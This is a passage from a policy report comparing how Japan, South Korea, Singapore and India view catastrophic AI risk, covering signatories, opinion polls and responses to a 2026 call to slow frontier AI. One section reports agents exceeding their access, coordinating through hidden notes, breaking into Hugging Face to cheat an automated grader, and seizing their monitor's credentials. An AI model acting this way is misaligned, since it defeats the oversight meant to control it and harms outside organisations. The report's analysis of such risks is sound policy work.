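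The wording of the red-lines text may have helped attract signatories. It mentions engineered pandemics and the loss of meaningful human control, but also mass unemployment, the manipulation of children and violations of human rights, so someone who works on present harms can sign it without ranking extinction above those harms.

### Invited scientists and government nominees

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are small meetings at which scientists agree on a joint statement. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first in October 2023. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants recommended prohibiting AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice that September they proposed international agreements for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai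 in 2025 they warned that some systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control.

Of the 47 participants the organisers name, two work in Singapore and none in Japan, South Korea or India. Kwok-Yan Lam, who directs Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at IMDA, signed the Venice statement. Lam's institute mostly tests for leaks and unsafe answers, but the statements he signed include a warning about AI that seeks power.

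Japan's absence from IDAIS shows little about Japanese scientists, because participation is by invitation and the dialogues exist to connect two groups. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes IDAIS members as leading AI scientists from China and the West, and compares the dialogues to the Pugwash meetings of the Cold War.

IDAIS also produced the nearest 2026 equivalent to the extinction statement, though the emphasis has moved from extinction to attacks that governments can already foresee. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories expected that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of the hacking abilities of a state. They said biological misuse would follow soon after, and treated the spread of hacking ability as a warning about biological risks and later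 dangers, including loss of control of autonomous systems.

By contrast, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, as Bengio and colleagues explain. The nominees on the 2025 panel included Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras (India), Hiroaki Kitano of Sony (Japan), Kyoung Mu Lee of Seoul National University (South Korea) and Denise Wong of IMDA (Singapore). They held four of the 30 national seats, or 13%.

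| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | India | How people joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 3 | Volunteered; organiser verified them |
| Red-lines call, 2025 | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 3 | At least 2 | Volunteered; organiser reviewed them |
| IDAIS | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | By invitation |
| International AI Safety Report panel, 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Government nomination |

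The last row does not measure how concerned a country's scientists are, because each government gets one seat regardless. A seat also does not imply agreement with the text, since the writers had full discretion over it and answered to Bengio as chair. A count of the writers would mainly reflect whom the chair's team recruited.

### ALIGN and other local efforts

Some work on catastrophic risk in these countries does not appear on any international list. In March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, Araya and the British AI safety company Conjecture held a Japan AI Alignment Conference in Tokyo. Alignment is research on making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Kanai and Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, later signed the statement.

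Japanese researchers later founded the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), with Yamakawa as a director. Shoka Kadoi, who follows its work closely, says that people from several disciplines use it to discuss alignment, including existential risk, mostly in Japanese. At a symposium celebrating its founding, representatives of Japan's AI safety institute and an industry association said they wanted to work with it.

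Yamakawa, Yusuke Hayashi and Yoshinori Okamoto have proposed a research field called Post-Singularity Symbiosis, the study of how humanity could survive and live well alongside superintelligent AI that people can no longer control. Unlike most of the official documents, it starts from loss of control as a serious possibility. Its name sounds optimistic, and a reader who searched Japanese research for the word "extinction" could easily miss it.

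Samuel Boger of the Singapore AI Safety Hub, an independent group, took part in the *Singapore Consensus 2026* alongside Shinyuk Kang of South Korea's institute. That institute does much of the visible work in South Korea, and the KAIST signatories give the subject some standing in universities. India's most important centre is Ravindran's at IIT Madras. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, October 2025) sets out a scheme for reporting AI failures.

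### Ravindran on existential risk and rogue agents

Ravindran led the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines and chaired the safety working group at the New Delhi summit, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. He sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI. He did not sign the 2023 statement and explained some of his objections to this way of talking about AI risk in a 2026 podcast with Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*

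He argued that AI could give hundreds of millions of people in poorer countries better health care, schooling and public services, so it would be wrong to open the conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk", a figure he probably did not mean as an estimate. He called "existential risk" one of the two most overused terms in AI safety. He also disagreed with many things in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, though he recommended the previous edition. He thought emotional dependence on AI was the most neglected risk.

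He also rejected the complaint that the summit had abandoned safety, and estimated that more than 60% of its events dealt with access, safety, cross-border cooperation and related matters. Because the figure includes events on access, it is nearly useless as a measure of attention to safety. His better evidence is that 22 countries endorsed a note on what national AI policies should cover, though he admitted that almost none would have supported anything prescriptive.

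By September his subject was AI agents that had broken out of their test environments. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, describe what happened at one leading laboratory. During training, copies of an unreleased model found that they could leave one another notes on an internal server. They had internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six, and staff noticed only when the server crashed. Later, in a test on nearly 900 security puzzles, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research, to learn how the automated grader worked and cheat it more convincingly. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. In a third episode, agents obtained the credentials for the security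 tool meant to monitor them.

People argued about whether the agents had gone rogue or had only done what training rewarded. Ravindran and Joshi think neither answer explains why such a swarm was running in a container too weak to hold it. They point to the vast sums investors have put into AI on the promise of artificial general intelligence, which they think give laboratories an incentive to press on when a model shows signs of it. The laboratory had removed the model's safeguards to measure its full abilities, which is normal in such tests, but had no monitoring in their place. It took about two months to understand what had happened.

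They want India to have independent checks of AI systems, tiered access to them, and mandatory incident reporting. They praise the country's existing guidelines but say it still needs experts whose daily job is to measure, monitor and inspect. These proposals go further than the guidelines that Ravindran's own committee wrote, which rely mostly on voluntary measures. Other Indians were asking for similar measures, and Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported a renewed debate over binding oversight and independent testing.

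Ravindran's June and September positions are compatible, because he objects to leading with a speculative probability and the Hugging Face attack had already happened. But the AI's own behaviour caused the attack, and tiered access as a remedy can depend on what a model is able to do. By the five questions for classifying a document, his proposal is therefore quite close to a policy on loss of control, even though he finds the term "existential risk" overused.

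### Other reasons for not signing

Low concern could explain the small number of signatures, but so could several other factors. One is language, which Yamakawa mentions. The campaigns began in English, while ALIGN's members talk mostly in Japanese. Language may partly explain why few people signed in Japan and South Korea, but it cannot explain why only four people signed in 2023 in India and Singapore, where scientists work in English.

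Not being asked is a better explanation for those two, and it is certainly the explanation for anyone IDAIS did not invite. Even an open letter spreads through acquaintances. The three KAIST professors appear one after another on the 2023 list, and so do Yamakawa and Koichi Takahashi of Keio University, which suggests that colleagues recruited one another. If so, the totals partly depend on how many people the organisers knew in Seoul or Bangalore. The conference in Tokyo, which had a British co-organiser, may be one reason Japan did best of the four.

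Institutional caution probably makes officials and grant-dependent professors less likely to sign, but there is little evidence for this. Lam and Ong both signed although they hold public posts, and the Beijing statement, which Lam signed, even recommended prohibiting several kinds of AI system. But both signed at small meetings they had been invited to, which an official may find easier than joining a public campaign.

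Disagreement with the wording is the best documented of these causes, though the evidence comes mainly from Ravindran. In 2023 a scientist could accept that AI might kill everyone and still decline to call this a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, particularly in a country where many people lack a doctor. Ravindran's case shows that a scientist can reject the wording without opposing the safeguards. One case cannot establish how many of his colleagues agree with him, and neither can a list of signatures, because it leaves out everyone who was never asked.

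## What opinion polls show about benefits and catastrophic risk

Polls avoid the main weakness of signature lists because pollsters can reach people whom no campaign would think to ask. But the large international surveys of attitudes to AI are less informative about views on catastrophic risk than their headlines suggest, because pollsters mostly asked how people feel about AI in ordinary use and whom they trust to regulate it.

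### Four separate questions

News reports often merge four separate attitudes: excitement about AI, nervousness about AI, trust in regulators, and the belief that AI could escape human control or threaten human survival. A nurse in Osaka might be excited about a machine that lifts patients but nervous about her job, and she might distrust the health ministry yet be quite sure that AI will never endanger humanity. An engineer in Bangalore might trust his government completely and still think AI is likely to cause human extinction.

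People can be both excited and nervous about AI. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that across 30 countries in 2025, an average of 52% of people were excited about products and services that use AI, while 53% said AI made them nervous. These figures total 105%, so at least 5% of people must have been both, and probably many more were.

In South Korea, excitement and worry about AI both rose between 2022 and 2024. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, compared 17 countries in those two years. South Korea was the only one where excitement rose, from 57% to 75%. Koreans' average level of worry also rose slightly, from 2.8 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

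### Excitement and concern

The best figures for comparing national populations come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In *How People Around the World View AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report whether people felt more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both about "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life". Pew interviewed people by telephone in Japan and South Korea and in person in India between January and April 2025. It did not survey Singapore.

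| | More excited | More concerned | Equally both | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 16% | 28% | 55% | 1% |
| South Korea | 22% | 16% | 61% | 1% |
| India | 16% | 19% | 39% | 26% |
| United States | 10% | 50% | 38% | 1% |
| Median of 25 countries | 16% | 34% | 42% | – |

South Korea had the smallest share of people in the survey who were mainly concerned about AI. It and Israel were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Japan's share of mainly excited people was at least as large as India's or the median country's, and its share of mainly concerned people was somewhat below the median.

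Much of the concern in Japan comes from older adults. Among Japanese adults, 14% of those under 35 and 16% of those aged 35 to 49 were mainly concerned, similar to Koreans, compared with 38% of those 50 and over. If the three age groups were the same size, Japan's overall figure would be about 23% instead of 28%. Pew reported no significant age gap of this kind in South Korea.

### Worry, benefits and use

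The Melbourne study covers all four countries. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Each person answered questions about one kind of AI: AI in general, generative AI, AI in human resources or AI in health care. The results therefore describe attitudes to familiar uses of AI much better than attitudes to frontier models.

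| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Concern about listed risks (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Worry (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Willingness to trust AI (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Say benefits outweigh risks | 41% | 49% | 47% | 55% |
| Employees who use AI at work | 51% | 67% | 77% | 96% |

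Japanese respondents expected the least benefit of the four countries, but they were also the least concerned about the listed risks. Their average concern tied with China's as the lowest in the study. This result fits poorly with the study's statement that 70% of people in Japan feel worried about AI. That 70% includes everyone who felt at least "moderately" worried, the middle of five possible answers, and Japan's average level of worry was barely higher than South Korea's.

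### Trust in regulators

Pew also asked how much people trusted various governments "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". In India, 89% had at least some trust in their own country, the highest figure in the survey. The figure was 55% in South Korea and 41% in Japan.

The Indian figure is hard to interpret because only 46% of Indians had heard even a little about AI; the rest had heard nothing or did not answer. So at least 43% of Indian adults trusted their country to regulate a technology they had not reported having heard of. Many were probably expressing confidence in India or its government more than a judgement about AI policy.

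In Japan, 41% of people trusted the United States to regulate AI, the same share that trusted Japan. In South Korea, 58% trusted the United States, slightly more than trusted their own country. Trust in the American government may matter more for severe risks, because it has more power over the companies that build the leading models. Only 7% of people in Japan, 21% in South Korea and 27% in India trusted China to regulate AI.

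Gillespie and colleagues asked whether existing laws and safeguards were adequate. In India, 73% of respondents thought they were, compared with 52% in Singapore, 37% in South Korea and 23% in Japan. India was also the only one of the 47 countries where fewer than half of respondents (48%) said that AI needed regulation. These answers could come from people who think AI is harmless or from people who think it is dangerous but well controlled.

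### Loss of control and extinction

Neither study asked whether AI could escape control or threaten human survival, so neither shows how many people in Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India believe it could. Pew's published questions on AI cover awareness, feelings about AI in daily life and trust in regulators. The Melbourne list of 13 risks includes cyberattacks, job loss, misinformation and system failure, but not loss of control or extinction.

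The Melbourne researchers built their list partly from open-ended answers to pilot surveys in Britain, the United States and Australia. Extinction may be missing from the list because respondents in those countries didn't mention it, or because of how the researchers grouped their answers. Its absence is therefore not evidence that people in Asia overlook the risk.

Of the present harms on the list, people in almost every country worried most about either cybersecurity or the loss of human contact, and people in every country worried least about either bias or environmental damage. Bias is central to the four governments' guidance on responsible AI, so this guidance does not simply reflect public worry. Officials may still be right to emphasise bias, since people who have never been refused a job or a loan by an AI system have little reason to think about it.

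In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a more recent poll by the British firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, Singapore and India but not South Korea. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Respondents could have chosen AI because of unemployment, deepfakes or extinction, so the result does not show how many were worried about catastrophic risk.

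General worry about AI is a poor measure of what people think about losing control of it, which the polls don't ask about. A Japanese pensioner who expects little from AI may also doubt that it will become powerful enough to be dangerous. A Korean programmer who expects AI to become extremely capable may be excited about it and fear losing control of it for that same reason. A useful poll would ask people how likely they think loss of control is and, separately, how much it worries them compared with other problems.

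The Pew and Melbourne interviews also took place before the events of 2026, including the release of Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. Pew has newer figures only for the United States. In June 2026, 52% of adults there were more concerned than excited about AI, up two points from a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2026). Opinion in Asia could have moved more than in the United States, especially in South Korea, where the American export control led to a public debate about dependence on foreign models.

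### Japan and the idea of an enthusiastic Asia

Commentators often describe Asia as optimistic about AI and the West as anxious. The pattern is clearest in Southeast Asia, where people are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Singapore is the only one of the four countries in that region.

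In a 2024 Ipsos survey, the roughly 1,000 respondents in Japan were much less hopeful than people elsewhere in Asia about what AI would do for their lives and society, although slightly more hopeful than in 2022. *AI Pessimism in Japan*, a March 2026 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo, examines the survey and suggests three causes: a bleak economic outlook, low trust in authorities and low use of AI.

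Some international evidence supports the economic explanation, as Ipsos found that excitement about AI tends to go with a favourable economic outlook. Japanese workers also worry about losing their jobs to AI, particularly younger workers and those on non-standard contracts. Japan is short of workers, but a shortage of carers does not protect an office clerk whose work a chatbot can do. The government's argument that Japan needs AI because its workforce is shrinking may therefore persuade employers more easily than employees.

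Low trust in regulation is another plausible explanation. In Pew's survey, 52% of Japanese people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 32% of those who were mainly concerned. Distrust could be making people anxious about AI, but their anxiety could also be making them doubt the regulators. South Korea has a similar gap (66% and 40%) but much less concern overall, so the gap alone cannot explain why Japan differs.

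The evidence for low use is stronger. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation cites OECD figures showing that about 19% of employees in Japan used AI at work, compared with 30 to 55% in other countries with comparable data. Gillespie and colleagues put the Japanese figure much higher, at 51%. But it had risen only two points since 2022, while South Korea's had risen from 51% to 67%. People who don't use AI have fewer chances to find it helpful, and pessimists have less reason to try it, so low use may be both a cause and an effect of pessimism.

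Ignorance of AI is a weaker explanation. Pew found that 53% of Japanese adults had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share of any country, compared with 21% in South Korea and 14% in India. In many countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are more excited about it, but Japan's level of excitement is ordinary. Many Japanese people seem to know about AI but haven't found a use for it. The most common reasons they give for not using it include not needing it and not knowing how.

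The Sasakawa Peace Foundation lists mostly concerns about present harms, such as privacy, unreliable information, copyright and the effect on students' thinking. It also cites a Kyodo News poll from April 2023 in which nearly 70% of people wanted regulation of AI development. Rules on developers could address either present harms or catastrophic risk. Three years later, the Japanese government was still relying on voluntary guidance.

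### Who answers an online survey in India

India's results in the Melbourne study look like the opposite of Japan's, but the Indian respondents were very unlike the country's population. Eighty-seven per cent had a university degree, including 40% with a postgraduate one. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that online respondents in emerging economies tend to be better educated, more urban, younger and richer than the general population.

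A hypothetical example shows how much the overrepresentation of graduates could matter. Suppose 80% of Indian graduates and 50% of other Indians are willing to trust AI. A sample with 87% graduates would then put overall willingness at 76%, the same figure the Melbourne study reports. If only 10% of all adults were graduates, the true national figure would be 53%.

Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries remained after adjusting for age and education. This supports the comparison between Indian and Japanese graduates. It gives less support to conclusions about the whole population, because the sample contained few Indians without a degree and all of them belonged to an online survey panel. Statistical adjustment cannot make up for the absence of people who never go online.

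Pew's face-to-face interviews reached more of them and found much less enthusiasm. Among Indians who answered (26% did not), 22% were mainly excited, 26% were mainly concerned and 53% were equally excited and concerned. The Japanese figures were fairly similar, at 16%, 28% and 55%. Indonesia's results suggest that the problem goes beyond India. Southeast Asia is supposedly the most optimistic region, yet only 14% of Indonesians in Pew's face-to-face survey were mainly excited, while 32% were mainly concerned.

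Online surveys can still show change among the people they reach. In the Melbourne study, the share of Indian respondents who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 72% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, one of the study's largest drops. If the samples were skewed toward educated people to a similar degree in both years, educated Indians had become noticeably less enthusiastic about AI.

### Middle answers

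People also differ in how readily they choose the middle of a scale. Suppose that in two countries, 60% of the people who take a side are worried about AI. If 20% of people in the first country and 40% in the second give a neutral answer, a poll will show 48% worried in the first (0.6 × 80%) and 36% in the second (0.6 × 60%). The second country will look less worried only because more of its people gave a neutral answer.

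On the Melbourne study's questions about safeguards, 27% of answers in Japan were neutral, compared with 25% in South Korea, 23% in Singapore and 13% in India. The simplest way to correct for these differences is to leave out the neutral answers, as the table does. For Pew's question on concern, the table leaves out people who were equally excited and concerned or did not answer.

| | Concerned, among people who took a side (Pew) | Safeguards adequate, among answers that took a side (Melbourne) |
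|---|---|---|
| Japan | 64% | 32% |
| South Korea | 42% | 49% |
| Singapore | – | 68% |
| India | 54% | 84% |

The correction assumes that people in the middle would have split the same way as everyone else, which may not be true. Some may really be neutral. Someone who feels hope and fear equally answered Pew accurately, and someone who has never heard of an AI law has good reason not to judge whether it is adequate.

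A habit of choosing middle answers can also make a country look more worried. The Melbourne researchers counted "moderately" worried as worried, so this habit raises their figure, whereas in Pew's survey it lowers the share who are mainly concerned. This helps explain why 70% of Japanese people were worried in the Melbourne study but only 28% were mainly concerned in Pew's.

Cut-off points can also exaggerate changes over time. The share of Indian respondents who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell by 17 percentage points, while the average answer fell from 5.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. Some respondents had probably moved from just above the cut-off to just below it.

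### Differences that survive the corrections

South Koreans are less concerned about AI than Japanese people are. The comparison is reliable because Pew asked the same question by telephone in both countries, and the 12-point gap is about three times what chance would normally produce in samples of this size. Leaving out the middle answers widens the gap to 22 points. Older Japanese people account for much of the gap, so it would be wrong to attribute it to national temperament.

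Confidence in AI safeguards is lower in Japan than in Singapore or India, even if every neutral Japanese answer is counted as favourable. On that assumption, 50% of Japanese respondents would have called the safeguards adequate, compared with 52% in Singapore and 73% in India. The comparison with South Korea is less secure, because the same assumption would put Japan ahead of South Korea's 37%.

The finding that AI use is low in Japan is also fairly reliable, because it appears in both the OECD and Melbourne figures and respondents were reporting what they do instead of rating their feelings. The exact level is uncertain. The evidence for Singapore's higher use and greater confidence in safeguards comes only from the Melbourne study, with no telephone or face-to-face survey to check it against.

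Educated Indians who are online may be exceptionally enthusiastic about AI, but the polls do not show the same enthusiasm across the whole country. Both studies, including Pew's with its broader sample, found that Indians trust their own government, but much of that trust comes from people who know little or nothing about AI. People in Japan expect less from AI than people in the other three countries do, but they are not unusually afraid of it. Their concern is below the international median in Pew's survey and among the lowest in the Melbourne study.

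## How the four governments answered the September 2026 call to slow AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could catch up. Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) describes this as a call for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop, and he expected progress to seem fast even at the lower speed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

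In the preceding months, AI models being tested by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had got into outside computer systems without permission. All three companies disclosed such incidents, as Lee (2026) reports in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. The incidents were rare. One review by Anthropic found three in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000, according to MK (2026) in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*. But developers run so many tests that even a rare failure will recur. One executive, Amodei, warned that within six to 12 months, AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

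President Trump rejected the call. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, he repeated his view that warnings about AI safety are a hoax. A week later, he and leading technology companies signed a voluntary safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Governments in Asia therefore knew that the US government, the only one with real power over the leading American developers, would not make them slow down.

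### Four questions for each government

| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it accept that control could be lost? | Yes, the prime minister named it as a security challenge | Partly; a senior official agreed that the risks had grown | Yes, it joined a declaration about models going "rogue" | Not in the finance minister's warnings, though its 2025 guidelines mention it |
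| Did it support slowing? | It did not ask for it | No, it openly put slowing second | It did not ask for it | It did not ask for it |
| What did it do instead? | Cyber defence and a draft law | Planned to build frontier models and speed up work on controlling them | Backed international standards, testing and guidance | Hosted a BRICS summit that promised access, skills and safety |
| What reason did it give? | Innovation and risk need attention at the same time | Slowing alone would widen the technology gap | People will not rely on AI they do not trust | Analysts, more than ministers, said that adoption was the nearer concern |

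South Korea answered most directly. Japan, Singapore and India mostly spoke about AI risk in general, so their positions on slowing AI have to be inferred from what they asked for and left out.

### South Korea

The appeal by American executives prompted South Korea's presidential AI strategy council to hold a seminar on 1 October about whether to slow AI development. 전자신문's *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”* (2026) summarised the council's position in its headline as "no AI slowdown". The council wanted South Korea to develop its own frontier models while improving verification and control even faster.

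Ha Jung-woo, the council's vice chairman, agreed that advances in AI had increased the danger. But he said South Korea needed safe frontier capability to become one of the top three AI powers and an irreplaceable part of the global AI supply chain. He wanted that capability to be safe, but he treated it as a fixed goal that safety measures had to fit around.

Kim Sung-hoon, the chief executive of Upstage, went further, saying that slowing down at home could make the gap with the big foreign companies permanent and deepen South Korea's dependence on them, according to iNews24's *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (2026). He thought the country should first acquire AI that can improve itself, and only then consider safeguards and slowing down in line with other countries. Upstage is a finalist in the national foundation model project, so Kim has a commercial interest in this order.

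Developing self-improving AI before discussing limits is also risky, because self-improvement is one of the abilities that worry people who want to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic days before Amodei's essay, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build it, and the scientists at the 2024 Beijing dialogue recommended prohibiting AI that improves itself autonomously. If every country waited until it had this ability before discussing limits, the limits would come too late to prevent anyone from acquiring it.

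Not everyone at the seminar was mainly concerned with catching up. Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said the categories in existing Korean rules (high-impact uses and training compute) were inadequate for managing the risks of frontier AI. Lee Han-ul, a vice president of the security company AIM Intelligence, wanted South Korea to be able to evaluate and control models independently while pursuing international cooperation. Acting on either view would be useful whether or not the country slowed down.

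### India

India was hosting a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, around the time Amodei's essay appeared. In their declaration, the leaders called for access to AI, safety, security and international cooperation, especially for the Global South, and promised digital skills. MK complains that the leaders recognised the risks of AI but proposed no restraint on frontier development.

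The complaint is accurate about the text but somewhat unfair as a judgement of India's response. Diplomats usually negotiate such declarations well in advance and could hardly have added an answer to an essay published a day or two earlier. Like the AI Impact Summit declaration, this one is better evidence of what India and its partners already wanted, although this time the leaders did mention safety.

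India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called AI a double-edged sword and warned of cyberattacks, fraud, manipulation of public opinion and election interference (Chatterjee, 2026, *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*). These are all forms of misuse, whereas in the incidents that prompted the September appeal, the models themselves went beyond their instructions.

CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) gives the usual explanation for India's lack of interest in slowing AI. India is not yet advancing the frontier, so analysts regard wider adoption, and dealing with its consequences, as more immediate. This is a good reason for Indian officials to spend most of their time on adoption, but it gives them little reason to oppose a slowdown elsewhere. A hospital in Bihar that has yet to use the models of 2025 would lose little if the models of 2027 arrived a year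 late. It would lose more if the delay also held up cheaper models or better support for Indian languages, so how much India would lose depends on what developers slow down.

The adoption argument also does not account for harm from abroad. Prashant Mali, a lawyer in Mumbai, told Chatterjee that India may not build frontier models "but India can certainly become the victim of one". An agent that escapes from a test in California can attack an Indian company's servers as easily as an American company's. Mali wants rules on what AI can do autonomously as well as on what it says.

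In response to the American pact, Indian industry experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) wanted a framework suited to India's languages, scale and many companies that build applications. They disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough. Their main examples, deepfakes and cyberattacks, were closer to Sitharaman's concerns than to Amodei's.

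MK, a journalist, makes the clearest Indian case for slowing AI. He is sceptical about predictions of extinction, but thinks governments should act because failures are already happening. He wants India to open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a temporary pause. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and governments would agree on capability levels that trigger more testing or a halt. In return, countries behind the frontier would get wider access to AI and public computing power. The proposal is his own, and he acknowledges that the Indian government has not publicly argued for slowing technical progress.

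### Singapore

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, responded on 17 September by comparing AI with civil aviation. Thousands of standards cover how companies build and service aircraft and how airports and airspace operate. Without them, she wrote, neither passengers nor crew would board, and the industry would never have grown. She expected AI to need similar standards eventually.

Teo proposed that, for now, Singapore build safeguards as it adopts AI. It would develop better tests, strengthen its ability to evaluate advanced models, and give organisations practical guidance. She said that safeguards "must keep pace" with AI, but she discussed achieving this only by speeding up the safeguards, not by slowing down AI.

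Taken literally, the comparison with aviation supports much stricter rules than Singapore has. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards, whereas Singapore's AI frameworks are voluntary and its safety institute cannot stop a release. Aviation also became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, but that method would not work for an irreversible loss of control over AI. A new aircraft endangers few people outside the site where it is tested, while several AI models reached other organisations' systems during testing.

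Five days later, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight". He joined the leaders of 19 other countries and the European Commission in a declaration led by Finland and Norway on controlling frontier AI. AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026) reports that the leaders warned of serious risks if frontier models are badly managed and go "rogue", meaning they act beyond their assigned task.

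The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols and governments to coordinate their standards. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and convene states when models cross certain capability levels. Such an institution would provide much of what a coordinated slowdown needs, although the request is not itself a call to slow down. The leaders added that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which addresses one of the main worries of countries behind the frontier.

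### Japan

Japan took longer to respond at the highest level. On 20 October its digital minister joined an online G7 meeting on AI security and the protection of young people. The chair issued a statement on the safety of frontier AI, and the ministers considered setting up a high-level group of specialists, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke online on 9 November at a meeting on AI security hosted by the French government. She said that the most advanced AI was creating new security challenges, such as loss of control and the use of AI in cyberattacks. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reports that she called international cooperation essential and hoped Japan would soon host an AI summit. She wanted countries to discuss how to promote innovation while dealing with the risks.

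Japan's prime minister named loss of control in a speech to other leaders, a notable change from the country's business guidelines, where it appears in footnotes. This brings the government's public language closer to that of the draft law, which would require providers to guard against an AI's own behaviour. But she spoke of innovation and safety together and did not address the case Amodei was writing about, in which a government has to choose between them.

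Most of what Japan did that autumn concerned attacks by people. On 6 November, Takaichi's ministers discussed an emergency cybersecurity package and released about ¥10 billion ($63 million) from reserve funds. The Prime Minister's Office's *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議* (2026) records her instruction that operators of critical infrastructure should report attacks within hours if possible, and on the same day at the latest, because AI has made attacks faster. The immediate reason for the package was a series of serious cyberattacks, not the September appeal. The package would still help against a rogue agent, since a power company can detect an intrusion without knowing whether a criminal or an AI started it.

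Japan's economic reasons for continuing had not changed either. Three days after the French meeting, Takaichi told robotics companies that AI-controlled robots would relieve labour shortages, particularly outside the big cities. Her government aims to have about 10 million such robots in use by 2040 and to win more than 30% of the world market (Prime Minister's Office, *フィジカルＡＩ関連企業との意見交換会*, 2026). She did not present this as a reason to reject a slowdown, and whether it is one depends on how much the robots need the newest models.

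### Who signed the Paris Call

The French meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. South Korea, Singapore and India do not appear on the published lists of signatories. Official lists conflict on whether Japan signed.

On 9 November, Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed the same six plus Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. Both lists could be right, since the declaration was still open to new endorsements, according to the Canadian page. The Dutch text and the French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), both include "verification" among the urgent priorities. The Canadian text does not, so it is probably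 an earlier version.

There is also evidence that Japan did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November. A day later, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that Takaichi had not signed. Both journalists may have relied on the first list. But the Dutch list also omits the Tokyo developer Sakana AI, which is on the Canadian list, so someone was still making changes and may have made a mistake. Japan may well have signed, but this is unconfirmed.

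Signing would show that Japan accepts loss of control as a subject for policy, which Takaichi's speech already shows, but not that it supports slowing AI. The signatories promised common methods for evaluating frontier models, including for loss of control, and promised to share information about serious incidents faster. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, which Japan's draft law would not cover. But the signatories set no shared limit on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

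The other three governments did not sign, but that does not show they were unconcerned. Seven weeks earlier, Singapore had joined the declaration led by Finland and Norway, which the Paris signatories cited as part of the groundwork for their own.

### The argument against slowing alone

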